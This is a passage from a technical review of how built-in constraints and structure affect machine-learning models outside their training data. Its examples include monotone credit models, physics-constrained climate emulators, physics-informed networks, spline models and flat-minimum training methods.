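The differences seem to depend on how each model's output changes beyond the training range. Boosted trees sum the outputs of many decision trees, each of which changes in steps. Above the last step, every borrower gets the same score. When Tan multiplied the inputs by eight, between 24% and 29% of borrowers shared the maximum score. Tan attributes the monotone recurrent network's weaker result partly to units that level off and compress large exposures, the limitation of tanh units that Sartor and colleagues describe. Totals and maximums grow in proportion to the inputs, so scaling hardly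 changes how a model based on them ranks borrowers.

The unconstrained recurrent networks became less accurate and more irregular. The simple one broke the rule 1,302 times on the original inputs and an average of about 4,750 times at each of the five levels of scaling.

The monotone recurrent network's advantage over the LSTM can't all be credited to the constraint, because the true risk in this test depended on a recency-weighted total and a maximum, the two values that network keeps. A plainer monotone recurrent network scored 0.846 on the original inputs, below both unconstrained recurrent networks, and Tan did not run the shift test on it. The true rule was also monotone by design, so the constraint could never be wrong. It could be wrong for real borrowers, since those who use more of their credit might sometimes be safer.

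Another shift hurt every model about equally. Tan tripled the exposures of a random half of the borrowers, as if some lenders had started reporting in a different currency. The monotone recurrent network's AUC fell to 0.775, and the other three models' AUCs fell to between 0.767 and 0.774. A safe borrower with tripled exposures can then get a higher risk score than a risky one whose exposures stayed the same. A monotone model can't correct this, because it can never lower a borrower's score when exposure rises.

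### Putting a large model's prediction inside a logit

An analyst who uses a pretrained tabular model such as Mitra or TabPFN can't choose its architecture, but the two-stage adapter of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, can still guarantee the direction of the response to cost. In the later version, the utility of mode i is

V(i) = logit part + gᵢ(q)

where q is the list of probabilities that the large model gives for that traveller's choices, and g is a small network that turns it into a correction. The logit comes first, with each cost coefficient written as −exp(θ) so that it must be negative, and stays frozen while training fits g.

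As long as q stays fixed, the correction is a constant. Raising a mode's cost then changes only the logit part, which lowers that mode's utility and its share. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, first for random splits and then for people or households absent from the training data:

| Test data | Logit | Mitra alone | TabPFN alone | Adapter with Mitra | Adapter with TabPFN |
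|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro, random | 63.7% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| London, random | 69.8% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Swissmetro, new people | 64.8% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| London, new households | 71.7% | 73.8% | – | 73.2% | – |

The adapter keeps most of the large model's advantage on Swissmetro. In London, the logit was already close to the large models, so there was less to gain.

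The order of training matters because a sign constraint doesn't prevent a coefficient from shrinking to almost zero. Wang and colleagues added the large model's prediction to a logit as an ordinary input and fitted everything together. This was slightly more accurate than the adapter, but in 16 of 50 training runs the cost coefficient fell to zero, which removed the direct response to cost without violating the constraint.

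When Wang and colleagues raised costs by 10%, the adapter predicted smaller changes in share than the logit did, between 48% and 90% as large. The adapter's correction moves many predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1, where the logit formula gives a smaller response. Neither set of forecasts has been checked against a real price change.

The guarantee no longer holds if the analyst reruns the large model at the new price. When Wang and colleagues did this for a 10% rise in London driving costs, the adapter predicted more driving in 8 of 10 training runs. On Swissmetro, the predicted direction was still correct, but the responses were 2.6 to 8.3 times as large as with q fixed.

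This limits what the adapter guarantees in a new city, where the analyst would have to compute q from local fares. Two travellers who differed only in their bus fare could get different corrections, and the one with the higher fare could get the higher predicted chance of taking the bus. A network with non-negative weights on the negative of the fare would prevent this. The adapter prevents it only when the analyst changes one traveller's fare after computing q, and the size of the response still depends on a cost coefficient from the original city.

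## Physical laws, symmetries and other built-in structure

The law of demand fixes only the direction of a response, but physics often supplies exact equations, such as the conservation of energy. A designer can build these equations into a network's loss, its output layer or its inputs. Climate modelling is a demanding test for such networks, because they must make predictions for a warmer climate than the one they were trained on.

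### Conservation laws

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to represent individual clouds. Researchers can train a network on detailed simulations to predict the clouds' combined effect on heat and moisture. An ordinary network does not exactly conserve energy and water, and the small errors can distort a long simulation.

Suppose a column of air holds 10 units of water, of which 7 will fall as rain and 3 will stay as vapour. An unconstrained network predicts 6.5 and 3.2, so 0.3 units are missing. A soft constraint adds λ × 0.3² to the loss, which pushes the total towards 10. With a hard constraint, the network predicts only the rain, and a fixed final layer computes the vapour as 10 minus the rain. The total is exactly 10 for any input and any weights.

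But the law limits only the sum of the errors. If the rain prediction is off by a and the vapour prediction by b, the squared violation is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

A network that predicts 4 units of rain and 6 of vapour satisfies the law exactly, but its errors are −3 and +3. The fixed layer also passes the rain error on to the vapour. If the network predicts 6.5 units of rain, the layer sets the vapour to 3.5, and the sum of the squared errors rises from 0.29 to 0.50. The projection described earlier, which splits the missing 0.3 equally, would have lowered it to 0.245.

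Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, derive this relation for any number of outputs. In their cloud network, the outputs computed from the laws had systematically larger errors, but giving those outputs more weight in the loss could correct this. In the training climate, the network's overall error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's.

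Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, tested such networks in a warmer climate. They simulated an ocean-covered planet and trained networks to predict 218 quantities subject to four laws covering energy, water and two kinds of radiation. Then they warmed the sea surface by 4°C. The table gives mean squared errors and the average violation of the laws.

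| Network | Error, training climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Violation, training climate | Violation, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Penalty with 1% of the weight in the loss | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Penalty with 50% of the weight | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Exact output layer | 169 | 567 | 0 | 0 |

In the warmer climate, the exact network still satisfied the conservation laws to within rounding error, as its design guaranteed, but its prediction error more than tripled and was only 10% below the unconstrained network's. The penalised networks predicted better than the exact one, even though they violated the laws far more often or more severely than they had in training. Beucler and colleagues warn in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints* that satisfying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training set, for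 instance in the tropics of a warmer climate.

Some laws concern rates of change across space. For example, an incompressible fluid must flow out of any small region as fast as it flows in. *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks* (2020) builds in laws of this kind by having the network output a potential, from which a fixed formula computes the flow. In two dimensions, with potential ψ, the flow can be

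u = ∂ψ/∂y, v = −∂ψ/∂x

The net outflow is ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, and the two terms cancel for any smooth ψ. The law therefore holds for every input, but ψ can still be wrong.

### Symmetries

On a level table, a ball that rolls 3 metres north after a northward push will roll 3 metres east after an equal push to the east. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g, such as this quarter turn, if

f(gx) = g f(x)

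so that turning the input turns the output in the same way. If the output should not change at all, like the label of a rotated photograph, the function is invariant, which is a special case.

Suppose the true function t has the same symmetry. The network's error on a rotated input is then

f(gx) − t(gx) = g f(x) − g t(x)

which is the original error, rotated. Rotation doesn't change its size, so a network trained only on northward pushes is exactly as accurate on eastward ones. Without the constraint, the training data would leave its predictions for eastward pushes undetermined.

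A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes it equivariant to shifts, at least away from the edges. It therefore could not have used location to tell Geirhos's stars from moons. To make an ordinary network equivariant to quarter turns, a designer can run it on four rotated copies of the input, rotate each output back and average the results.

The guarantee covers only the chosen transformation, so it doesn't extend to a push twice as hard. It also weakens if the symmetry is only approximate. If the table slopes slightly and the ball rolls 3.4 metres east, a network that is perfect for northward pushes will be off by 0.4 metres. In general, rotation can increase the error by at most the amount by which the true function departs from the symmetry. Collecting eastward pushes wouldn't remove this error, because the network must predict the same distance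 in both directions. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of AI in physics, notes that success often depends on how well an architecture matches the geometry and symmetries of the problem.

### Inputs that change less as the climate warms

A change of variables can make a warm atmosphere look more like a cool one, even though warming does not simply rotate or shift the input. At sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 14.5 grams of water vapour at 20°C and 18.5 grams at 24°C. At 80% of its capacity, the warmer air holds 14.8 grams, more than the cooler air could hold at all. A network trained only on the cooler air would have to extrapolate if it received humidity in grams. If it received relative humidity, the share of the maximum, air at 80% of its capacity would give the same input at both temperatures.

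Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, made this change and two others. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and rescaled the heat carried by evaporation according to how dry the air near the surface was. They trained networks in a cold climate and tested them in a climate 8°C warmer, and also transferred networks between an ocean planet and one with continents. The table gives mean squared errors, with a linear model for comparison.

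| Training data → test data | Network, raw inputs | Network, transformed inputs | Linear model, raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet → same | 172 | 169 | 288 |
| Cold ocean planet → 8°C warmer | 2,167 | 422 | 759 |
| Cold planet with continents → 8°C warmer | 709 | 292 | 508 |
| Cold ocean planet → cold planet with continents | 1,098 | 297 | 242 |
| Warm ocean planet → warm planet with continents | 1,354 | 1,241 | 507 |
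| Cold planet with continents → cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 | 299 |

Transforming the inputs did not reduce accuracy in the training climate, and it prevented most of the added error from warming. On the warm ocean planet, the network with transformed inputs had an error of 422, not far above the 362 of a raw-input network trained in that climate. The improvement was much larger than that from the conservation laws, though the two experiments used different amounts of warming.

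The results were less consistent when the geography changed. The transformation barely helped with transfer from the warm ocean planet to the warm planet with continents, and it made predictions worse for transfer from the cold planet with continents to the cold ocean planet. It was designed for warming, and the evaporation formula works less well over land. Adding two standard regularisation methods (dropout and batch normalisation) cut the error of 1,241 to 567, which was still higher than the linear model's.

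Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, retested the humidity and buoyancy inputs with 4°C of warming, using simulations from another of the three atmospheric models in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*. In the warmer climate, R² (1 for perfect predictions) fell from 0.72 to 0.26 with raw inputs and from 0.72 to 0.46 with the transformed inputs. Their own method, CERA, learns its features from the data instead of using hand-made ones, and penalises the Wasserstein distance between the two climates' features. Its R² fell from 0.75 to 0.53. CERA needs inputs from the warmer climate but not the correct outputs. When Liu and O'Gorman added heating by radiation to the task, CERA and the transformed inputs did about equally well in the warmer climate.

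The network with hand-made inputs also predicted too little rain throughout the tropics of the warmer climate, in both average and extreme conditions. One possible reason is that air at 80% relative humidity contains more water when it is warmer, and so can produce more rain. A transformation that removes the warming from the network's inputs may also remove this difference.

Both studies compared the networks' predictions with finished simulations. Neither ran these networks inside a climate model, where their errors would affect their later inputs.

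### Physics-informed networks beyond their training interval

A physics-informed neural network takes a place x and a time t and outputs a physical quantity u(x, t), such as the temperature along a metal rod. Training minimises

error at the known starting and boundary values + λ × average squared residual

The residual is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the governing equation. For heat in a rod, it is the rate of change of the predicted temperature u over time, minus a constant times the second derivative of u in space. Training computes the residual at selected places and times, called collocation points, where no measurements are needed.

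The equation holds at all times, so a network that has learned to obey it might be able to predict the future. *VERaiPHY* describes this as possible in principle but advises checking. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *DPM* that these networks did poorly on many benchmarks at times later than those in training.

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks on four equations for times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to 1. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the relative error was 0.3% within the training interval and 53% beyond it. The average residual rose from 0.008 to 1.2, so the network's predictions no longer satisfied the equation either. Once the network fitted the training interval, larger networks, more collocation points and longer training did not improve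 extrapolation.

As with the slope penalty on surveyed trips, the cause is that training checks the equation only up to time 0.5. Beyond that, the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. These networks usually have tanh units, and Dakhmouche and Gorji prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that tanh and sigmoid networks with a single input approach a constant exponentially fast as that input moves away from the training range. Physical systems rarely level off at the point where the training data end.

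Yet the networks extrapolated almost perfectly for the two diffusion equations that Fesser and colleagues tested. The researchers split each solution into waves of different lengths. In the diffusion problems, the waves faded but their proportions stayed the same. In the other two problems, the proportions changed over time, and the networks did not predict this change. Networks also extrapolated well on a solution with many short waves that all faded together, so fine detail alone doesn't explain the failures. The evidence comes from four equations and some variations on them, so it suggests what to look for but doesn't establish a general rule.

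*An extrapolation-driven network architecture for physics-informed deep learning* (2024) also finds that extrapolation depends much more on the equation than on the size of the network or the number of points, and suggests that results will be better when the solution changes slowly. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025) describes a network by Qin and colleagues that learned from the early part of a simulation and correctly predicted how a plasma wave would fade later. The problem was one-dimensional, and the review notes that nobody has tested such extrapolation in higher dimensions.

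An obvious remedy is to enforce the equation at later times too. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025), in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, trained networks up to time 0.5 and then retrained the last layer on 80 collocation points between 0.5 and 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1, the relative error fell by about 40% on average across three equations. But much of that gain came from changing the hidden units in the last layer. With ordinary tanh units, the extra points lowered the error on the three equations only from 0.20 to 0.17, from 0.15 to 0.13 and from 0.09 to 0.08.

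Networks that learn from many solved examples have similar trouble. Some are trained, with a physics penalty, to map any starting condition to its solution. According to *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (2026), PI-DeepONet, one such design, generalises well within the training distribution but becomes unreliable with new types of boundary, parameters outside the training range, or starting conditions made up of waves very different from those in training. Another, PINO, extrapolates better. Dakhmouche and Gorji note that large pretrained time-series models do well at short range but can be less accurate than simple linear or seasonal forecasts at long range.

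The proposed improvement combines subnetworks of different depths. This reduced the extrapolation error on a sine curve from 1.172 to 0.082 but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.0018 to 0.0076. Each subnetwork still levels off eventually, so by the paper's theorem the combination can't continue a sine curve indefinitely.

### Wrong solutions that obey the equation

Training over the whole period of interest would avoid extrapolation in time, but a network can have a small residual and still be wrong. Consider a quantity that changes at the rate

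x′ = x − x³

A solution that starts at x = 0.1 grows to about 0.9 by time 3 and then settles at 1. But x = 0 also satisfies the equation exactly, because the rate of change there is zero. A network's prediction can therefore start at 0.1, fall to 0 and stay there. It violates the equation only briefly at the beginning, which adds little to an average over a long period.

Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, found that such resting points create false optima, which can have a lower loss than the optimum near the true solution. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, trained 250 networks on the equation above, with various starting values and durations chosen to be difficult. Only two found the right solution. Babic and colleagues then used the further fact that 0 is unstable, meaning that the slightest disturbance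 moves x away from it. All 250 networks succeeded when training penalised settling at unstable points. On an oscillator with two stable resting positions, the same penalty raised the success rate only from 30% to 70%.

A network can also satisfy the equation at the collocation points and violate it between them. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, studied an equation describing a pattern that moves at constant speed. At high speed, their network predicted zero almost everywhere. Its training loss was low, but the residual was large at points it had not trained on. For a wave equation, earlier researchers had succeeded with 10,201 collocation points and high numerical precision. Andersen and Matsubara kept the precision but used 144 points, and training failed. It succeeded with the same 144 points when they added a smoothness penalty on the residual.

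This is ordinary overfitting, with collocation points in place of training examples. *Sub-Sequential Physics-Informed Learning with State Space Model* (2025) proves that enforcing an equation at finitely many points does not guarantee a correct solution. *ProPINN* (2025) adds that points in the interior constrain only the network's slopes. The correct values must spread inwards from the boundary during training, and if they don't, the network may settle on a trivial solution. A small residual is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially if it is measured only at the training points. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) gives an example where the residual was nearly zero but the predicted temperatures were far from the exact ones. A network trained on data without the equation did better.

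### Learning about states that nobody has observed

Scientists often have measurements of a system but no equation for it. They may then train a network to reproduce the system's behaviour, which raises the question of what the network can learn about conditions absent from the data.

The equation x′ = x − x³ has two stable resting points. Every positive starting value leads to 1 and every negative one to −1. The set of starting values that lead to the same long-run behaviour is called a basin. If all the data come from the positive basin, the true equation fits them, but so does one that uses x − x³ for positive values and x − x³/4 for negative ones. The two formulas join smoothly at zero. Under the second equation, negative values settle at −2, and no amount of positive data can distinguish it from the true one.

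Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. If a model can represent any smooth rule, infinitely many rules reproduce the observed basins of attraction perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. Generalising in such systems therefore requires assuming something about the form of the rule.

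One sufficient assumption is that the rule is a weighted sum of functions from a known list. If the list is x, x² and x³, data from the positive basin determine the weights as 1, 0 and −1, which also give the correct behaviour for negative values. Göring and colleagues proved that a single path through one basin can be enough to recover the whole system if the list contains the right functions.

The theorem excludes paths that satisfy an algebraic relation among the listed functions, because such a path leaves the rest of the system undetermined. For example, if a system with two variables moves around the circle x² + y² = 1, adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1 to its equations doesn't change its behaviour on the circle, where that expression is zero, but does change the equations elsewhere.

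The researchers also trained three types of flexible model, including a recurrent network, 50 times each on data from only one basin of a two-basin oscillator. The models reproduced that basin but generally failed on the other. The same architectures could learn both basins when the data included both, so they were capable of representing the right answer.

Training also moved networks away from the correct solution. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins and retrained each 20 times on data from only one. Error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, while error on the basin used for retraining hardly changed. The correct solution was a saddle point of the loss rather than a minimum, so the loss could still fall in some directions. Removing the other basin's data increased the number of such directions. Randomly initialised networks also tended to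 have only one resting point, a simplicity bias that favours the wrong solution here.

A list of functions works well for many textbook systems in physics, chemistry and ecology, whose equations are polynomials. Göring and colleagues doubt that it would suit the climate or the brain. If the list omits a necessary function, the model may be accurate only near the data or not at all. A very long list doesn't solve the problem, because many combinations of functions can fit the same observations.

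## Smoothness, additive structure and flat minima

The law of demand and the conservation of energy are facts about the task. A designer who knows no such facts can still require a network to be simple, for example by limiting how steeply its output can change or how many inputs can interact at once. Other methods apply a similar idea to the weights, by searching for values where small changes hardly affect the loss.

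### Limits on steepness

A function's Lipschitz constant, K, is its steepest slope anywhere. For any two inputs a and b,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K × distance between a and b

A small constant limits the harm that a shift can do. Suppose that a network's average absolute error on the training data is e, and that the input-output rule is the same in both domains. Moving from a training trip to a slightly different one changes the true answer by at most K(true) × distance, and the network's answer by at most K(network) × distance. Pairing the new trips with training trips and averaging gives

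average error in the new domain ≤ e + [K(true) + K(network)] × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of inputs. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) relies on a bound of this kind, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves a similar one for the loss.

In the earlier price example, true demand and the network's prediction both change by at most 12.5 percentage points per unit of price. If every price rises by 0.1, the average error can grow by at most 2.5 points. If every price rises by 4, the bound allows an error of 100 points, so it rules out no possible error, while the network's actual average error would be about 21 points.

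A tighter bound would need more information about the shift than its average size. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) shows that the worst shift of a given average size can increase the loss by the full amount the bound allows, for instance when the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate however far the input moves.

Flattening the network helps only up to a point, because it doesn't change K(true), which depends on the travellers. A completely flat network has a K of zero, but its average error on the training prices would be about 16 points, and the bound for a price rise of 4 would still be 66 points. Like the Ben-David bound, this bound does not account for the direction of the response.

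The usual soft version is the gradient-norm penalty, which penalises squared slopes and flattened the demand curves in Feng and colleagues' tests. It goes back at least to Drucker and LeCun's 1992 paper on "double backpropagation", which *DREG* (2026) cites. Training usually measures these slopes only at the training examples, whereas K is the steepest slope anywhere. *DSP-Reg* (2026) sets out the approximation behind such methods, that the change in output is roughly the slope times the change in input. This holds only for very small changes in input.

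*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) concentrates the penalty on features associated with shortcuts to preserve useful responses, and reports that even a small penalty improves out-of-domain results. The method must have some way to identify the shortcuts, so it is no longer a purely general preference for smoothness.

### Additive models and roughness

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up. A version with pairwise terms also includes a surface for each pair of inputs:

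f(x) = constant + sum of fᵢ(xᵢ) + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pairwise model can't represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once, and this restriction lets it predict some combinations of inputs that are missing from the data. Suppose a survey classifies travellers as young or old, trips as long or short, and fares as high or low, and contains every combination except old people making long trips at high fares. A pairwise model has seven free parameters, so the seven observed combinations determine its prediction for the eighth. That prediction is exactly right if the true rule has no three-way effect, and otherwise is wrong by the size of that effect.

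The curves are often splines, which pass through adjustable heights θ at fixed input values called knots. A roughness penalty adds

(θ₁ − 2θ₂ + θ₃)²

for each set of three neighbouring knots. Heights of 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line and cost nothing, while heights of 1, 3 and 2 cost 9. Unlike the gradient-norm penalty, this allows a steep line and discourages changes of slope. In the price example, the network's utilities at prices of 4.8, 5.8 and 6.8 are −0.4, −0.9 and −0.6, which would cost 0.64. The true utility is straight and would cost nothing. At knots with no data nearby, the penalty favours continuing the last slope, which is correct here but would be wrong if the true curve bent.

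ReLU networks can't use a curvature penalty of this kind directly, because their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Shortcut Invariance* includes a curvature term in its penalty, so it uses a smoother unit.

### A spline model against boosted trees

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether such a model handles missing regions better than LightGBM, a popular program for training boosted decision trees. They used 40 tabular datasets with numerical inputs and outputs. For each dataset, an evolutionary algorithm searched for connected regions inside the data where a simple model trained on the remaining data predicted worst. The simple model usually averaged the nearest training examples. The final comparison used the hardest of these regions as test sets.

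The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test outputs and negative for a worse model. The spline model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets when testing moved from ordinary test data to the carved regions. The average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488.

Two datasets account for much of that average. The median advantage was about 0.12, and without those two the mean would be 0.10. On one, which covers interest rates, the spline model kept an R² of 0.90 while LightGBM fell to −0.28. The other, which covers laptop prices, had the largest advantage, 2.117, with an R² of about zero for the spline model and below −2 for LightGBM. Both scores are below zero in the supplementary results, so the researchers' rules should have excluded that dataset.

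Those rules excluded the other 18 datasets, mostly because both models had a negative R² in the carved regions. The exclusions removed the spline model's worst failures. On two computer-activity datasets, its R² fell from about 0.98 to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's fell to between −5 and −6. Including these two would change the average advantage from 0.247 to about −14, although the median would still be about 0.10. The spline model therefore usually lost less accuracy than LightGBM, but it could fail far more severely.

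Part of the reason may be that Dimitriadis and colleagues include a roughness penalty in their formula but set its weight to zero. Their model had up to 64 knots for each input, and where data were missing, the main restraint on the curves was a penalty on the size of the heights and weights. They noticed that some fitted curves bent sharply in regions without data. Trees mostly repeat values learned from nearby examples, so they are less likely to produce extreme predictions.

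The comparison also can't isolate the effect of additive structure, because LightGBM differs from the spline model in more than the absence of that constraint. The choice of test regions might have favoured splines, since regions where a nearest-neighbour model predicts poorly may be especially hard for trees. As in the wavy-surface example, every test region lay inside the data.

A pairwise model can also be too simple for the task. The position of a simulated robot arm, for example, depends on several joints together. On this task, the spline model scored 0.61 on ordinary test data and 0.12 in the carved regions, while LightGBM scored 0.82 and 0.47.

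### Reconstructing unfamiliar images

A medical scanner records X-rays from many angles, and software reconstructs the image x from the measurements y. A standard method minimises

½ × (mismatch between x and y)² + λ × R(x)

where the regulariser R assigns a high cost to implausible images. Total variation, a classical choice that needs no training, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Researchers can also learn R from example images, or replace it with a generative model, which has learned to turn random noise into images like those in its training data.

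In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) compared these approaches on scans of walnuts. They trained the models first on walnuts and then on human organs, synthetic ellipses or celebrity faces. The simplest learned regulariser had about 10,000 weights, a more flexible one had 4 million, and the diffusion models, a common type of generative model, had about 80 million.

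With 128 scanning angles, three of the four generative methods did worse than total variation whichever unfamiliar dataset they were trained on, and the fourth did better only after training on faces. The 10,000-weight regulariser was the only method whose pixel error was always lower than total variation's. The 4-million-weight regulariser did well after training on organs or faces, but after training on ellipses its walnut reconstructions had patches of uniform brightness. Simplicity therefore reduced the influence of the training images, though they could still affect a learned regulariser's reconstructions.

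The constraint reduced accuracy when the training images were also walnuts. With 16 angles, the smallest model's squared pixel error was roughly three times that of the 4-million-weight regulariser, and the best generative methods also outperformed the smallest model.

Denker and colleagues also found that when measurements were scarce, the generative methods often filled the gaps with realistic structures that were not in the walnut, while the learned regularisers produced blur. The invented structures could agree with the measurements to within the expected noise, because with few angles many images fit the same data. A doctor can see that a blurred area is uncertain, but may mistake an invented detail for real anatomy. An average pixel score doesn't distinguish these faults because it counts both as error.

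Denker and colleagues suspect that large models follow their training data too closely. However, their methods differ both in size and in how they use the measurements. Among the generative methods, those that enforced agreement with the measurements more carefully did much better, so model size alone can't explain the results.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Different settings of a network's weights can give the same training loss but react differently to small changes. Researchers call a minimum flat if the loss stays low nearby and sharp if it rises quickly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima by minimising the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each training step has four parts:

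1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to the original weights and use the second gradient to update them.

Suppose that a narrow minimum has a loss of 50w² and a wide one a loss of 0.1 + w², where w is the distance from the bottom. Ordinary training favours the narrow minimum because its lowest loss is zero. SAM instead compares the worst losses within a distance ρ of the bottom. With ρ = 0.1, these are 0.5 for the narrow minimum and 0.11 for the wide one, so SAM favours the wide one.

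*Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) gives a reason to expect flat minima to help in a new domain. A shift in the data can act like a change in the weights. If a model predicts w × x, making every input 10% larger has the same effect on its predictions as making w 10% larger. A network at a flat minimum should tolerate such a change if it is small enough to stay within the flat region.

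*DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAM can find a minimum that is flat only for the average loss across domains. If one domain's loss is 1 + 4w and another's is 1 − 4w, their average is 1 for every w, but each domain's loss changes quickly with w. DGSAM therefore moves the weights uphill on each training domain's loss in turn, then updates them using the collected gradients. With S training domains, this takes S + 1 gradient calculations, compared with 2S for SAM.

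Across five image collections, networks trained on all but one of a collection's domains and tested on the domain left out averaged 63.8% accuracy with ordinary training, 64.5% with SAM and 67.2% with DGSAM. On DomainNet, the largest collection, DGSAM reduced average sharpness from 4.79 to 2.98 in the training domains and from 70.59 to 42.46 in an unseen one. The loss was still far more sensitive to changes in the weights in the unseen domain than in the training domains, so most of the flatness did not carry over to the unseen domain.

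### Averaging weights

Another way to reach a flat minimum is to average the weights that a network passes through during training. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) saves the weights after every update, starting when the validation loss first stops falling and ending when it has risen clearly above its earlier level. It then averages the saved weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

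SWAD raised average accuracy on held-out domains in the same five collections from 63.3% to 66.9%. Part of this gain came from longer training, because Cha and colleagues tripled the number of updates on DomainNet. When they retrained the ordinary network themselves, it averaged 64.2%, which reduces the gain to 2.7 points.

In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of networks trained separately from the same pretrained starting point. On the artworks in Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 62.9% for a single network to 67.3% for an average of 20.

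In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar benefit from one training run. At each step, their method temporarily resets a new random selection of the weights (80% or 90%, depending on the architecture) to their pretrained values and updates only the rest. After training, it rescales the weights to approximate an average over all the random mixtures.

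The table gives average accuracy on the five collections for ResNet-50 networks.

| Study | Method | Accuracy on held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Ordinary training | 63.8% |
| | SAM | 64.5% |
| | SWAD | 66.9% |
| | DGSAM | 67.2% |
| | DGSAM with SWAD | 67.8% |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | Ordinary training | 67.8% |
| | Predictions averaged over 18 networks | 68.8% |
| | Weights averaged over 18 networks | 69.0% |
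| | High-Rate Mixout | 69.1% |

Ordinary training in the second study did as well as the best method in the first, so differences in training set-up can matter as much as the choice of method. Only comparisons within a study are informative.

High-Rate Mixout's gain of 1.35 points came mostly from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.4%. The average gain on the other four collections was only 0.2 points. With a vision transformer, another type of image network, Mixout raised average accuracy from 65.4% to 66.3%, but averaging 18 networks reached about 67%. Mixout needed about 70% of the computation of one ordinary training run, whereas the averages needed 18 runs.

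Staying close to the pretrained weights doesn't by itself seem to explain Mixout's benefit. On Office-Home, a penalty on distance from those weights raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.6%, while Mixout reached 72.1%.

### Whether flatness is the cause

Cha and colleagues support their method with a bound on error in the new domain. Simplified, it is

worst training loss near the chosen weights + ½ × distance between the domains + allowance for sampling error

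A flatter minimum lowers the first term of the bound. Ramé and colleagues object that it leaves the second unchanged, so the bound gives the same benefit from flatness however large the shift. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter bound that connects flatness to a model's tolerance of changed data. *Flat-LoRA* (2024) provides some experimental support. It added a search for flat minima to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a network through small added matrices. The gain in accuracy on degraded photographs grew from 1.38 points at the mildest level of degradation to 3.56 at the most severe.

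Flatter networks are not always more accurate. Ramé and colleagues found that SAM and weight averaging reached similarly flat minima on Office-Home, but weight averaging was more accurate on the held-out artworks. Combining the two gave even flatter minima without improving accuracy. Across the five collections, Cha and colleagues found that adding SAM to SWAD lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Song and colleagues found that DGSAM and SWAD did work better together, but DGSAM also changes how training combines the domains, so its success can't be credited to flatness alone.

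Flatness is also hard to define. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that it can be rescaled without changing what a network computes. For example, a network that multiplies a positive input by one weight and then by another gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. A measure of flatness can correct for this, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even corrected measures were poor guides to how well modern networks generalise.

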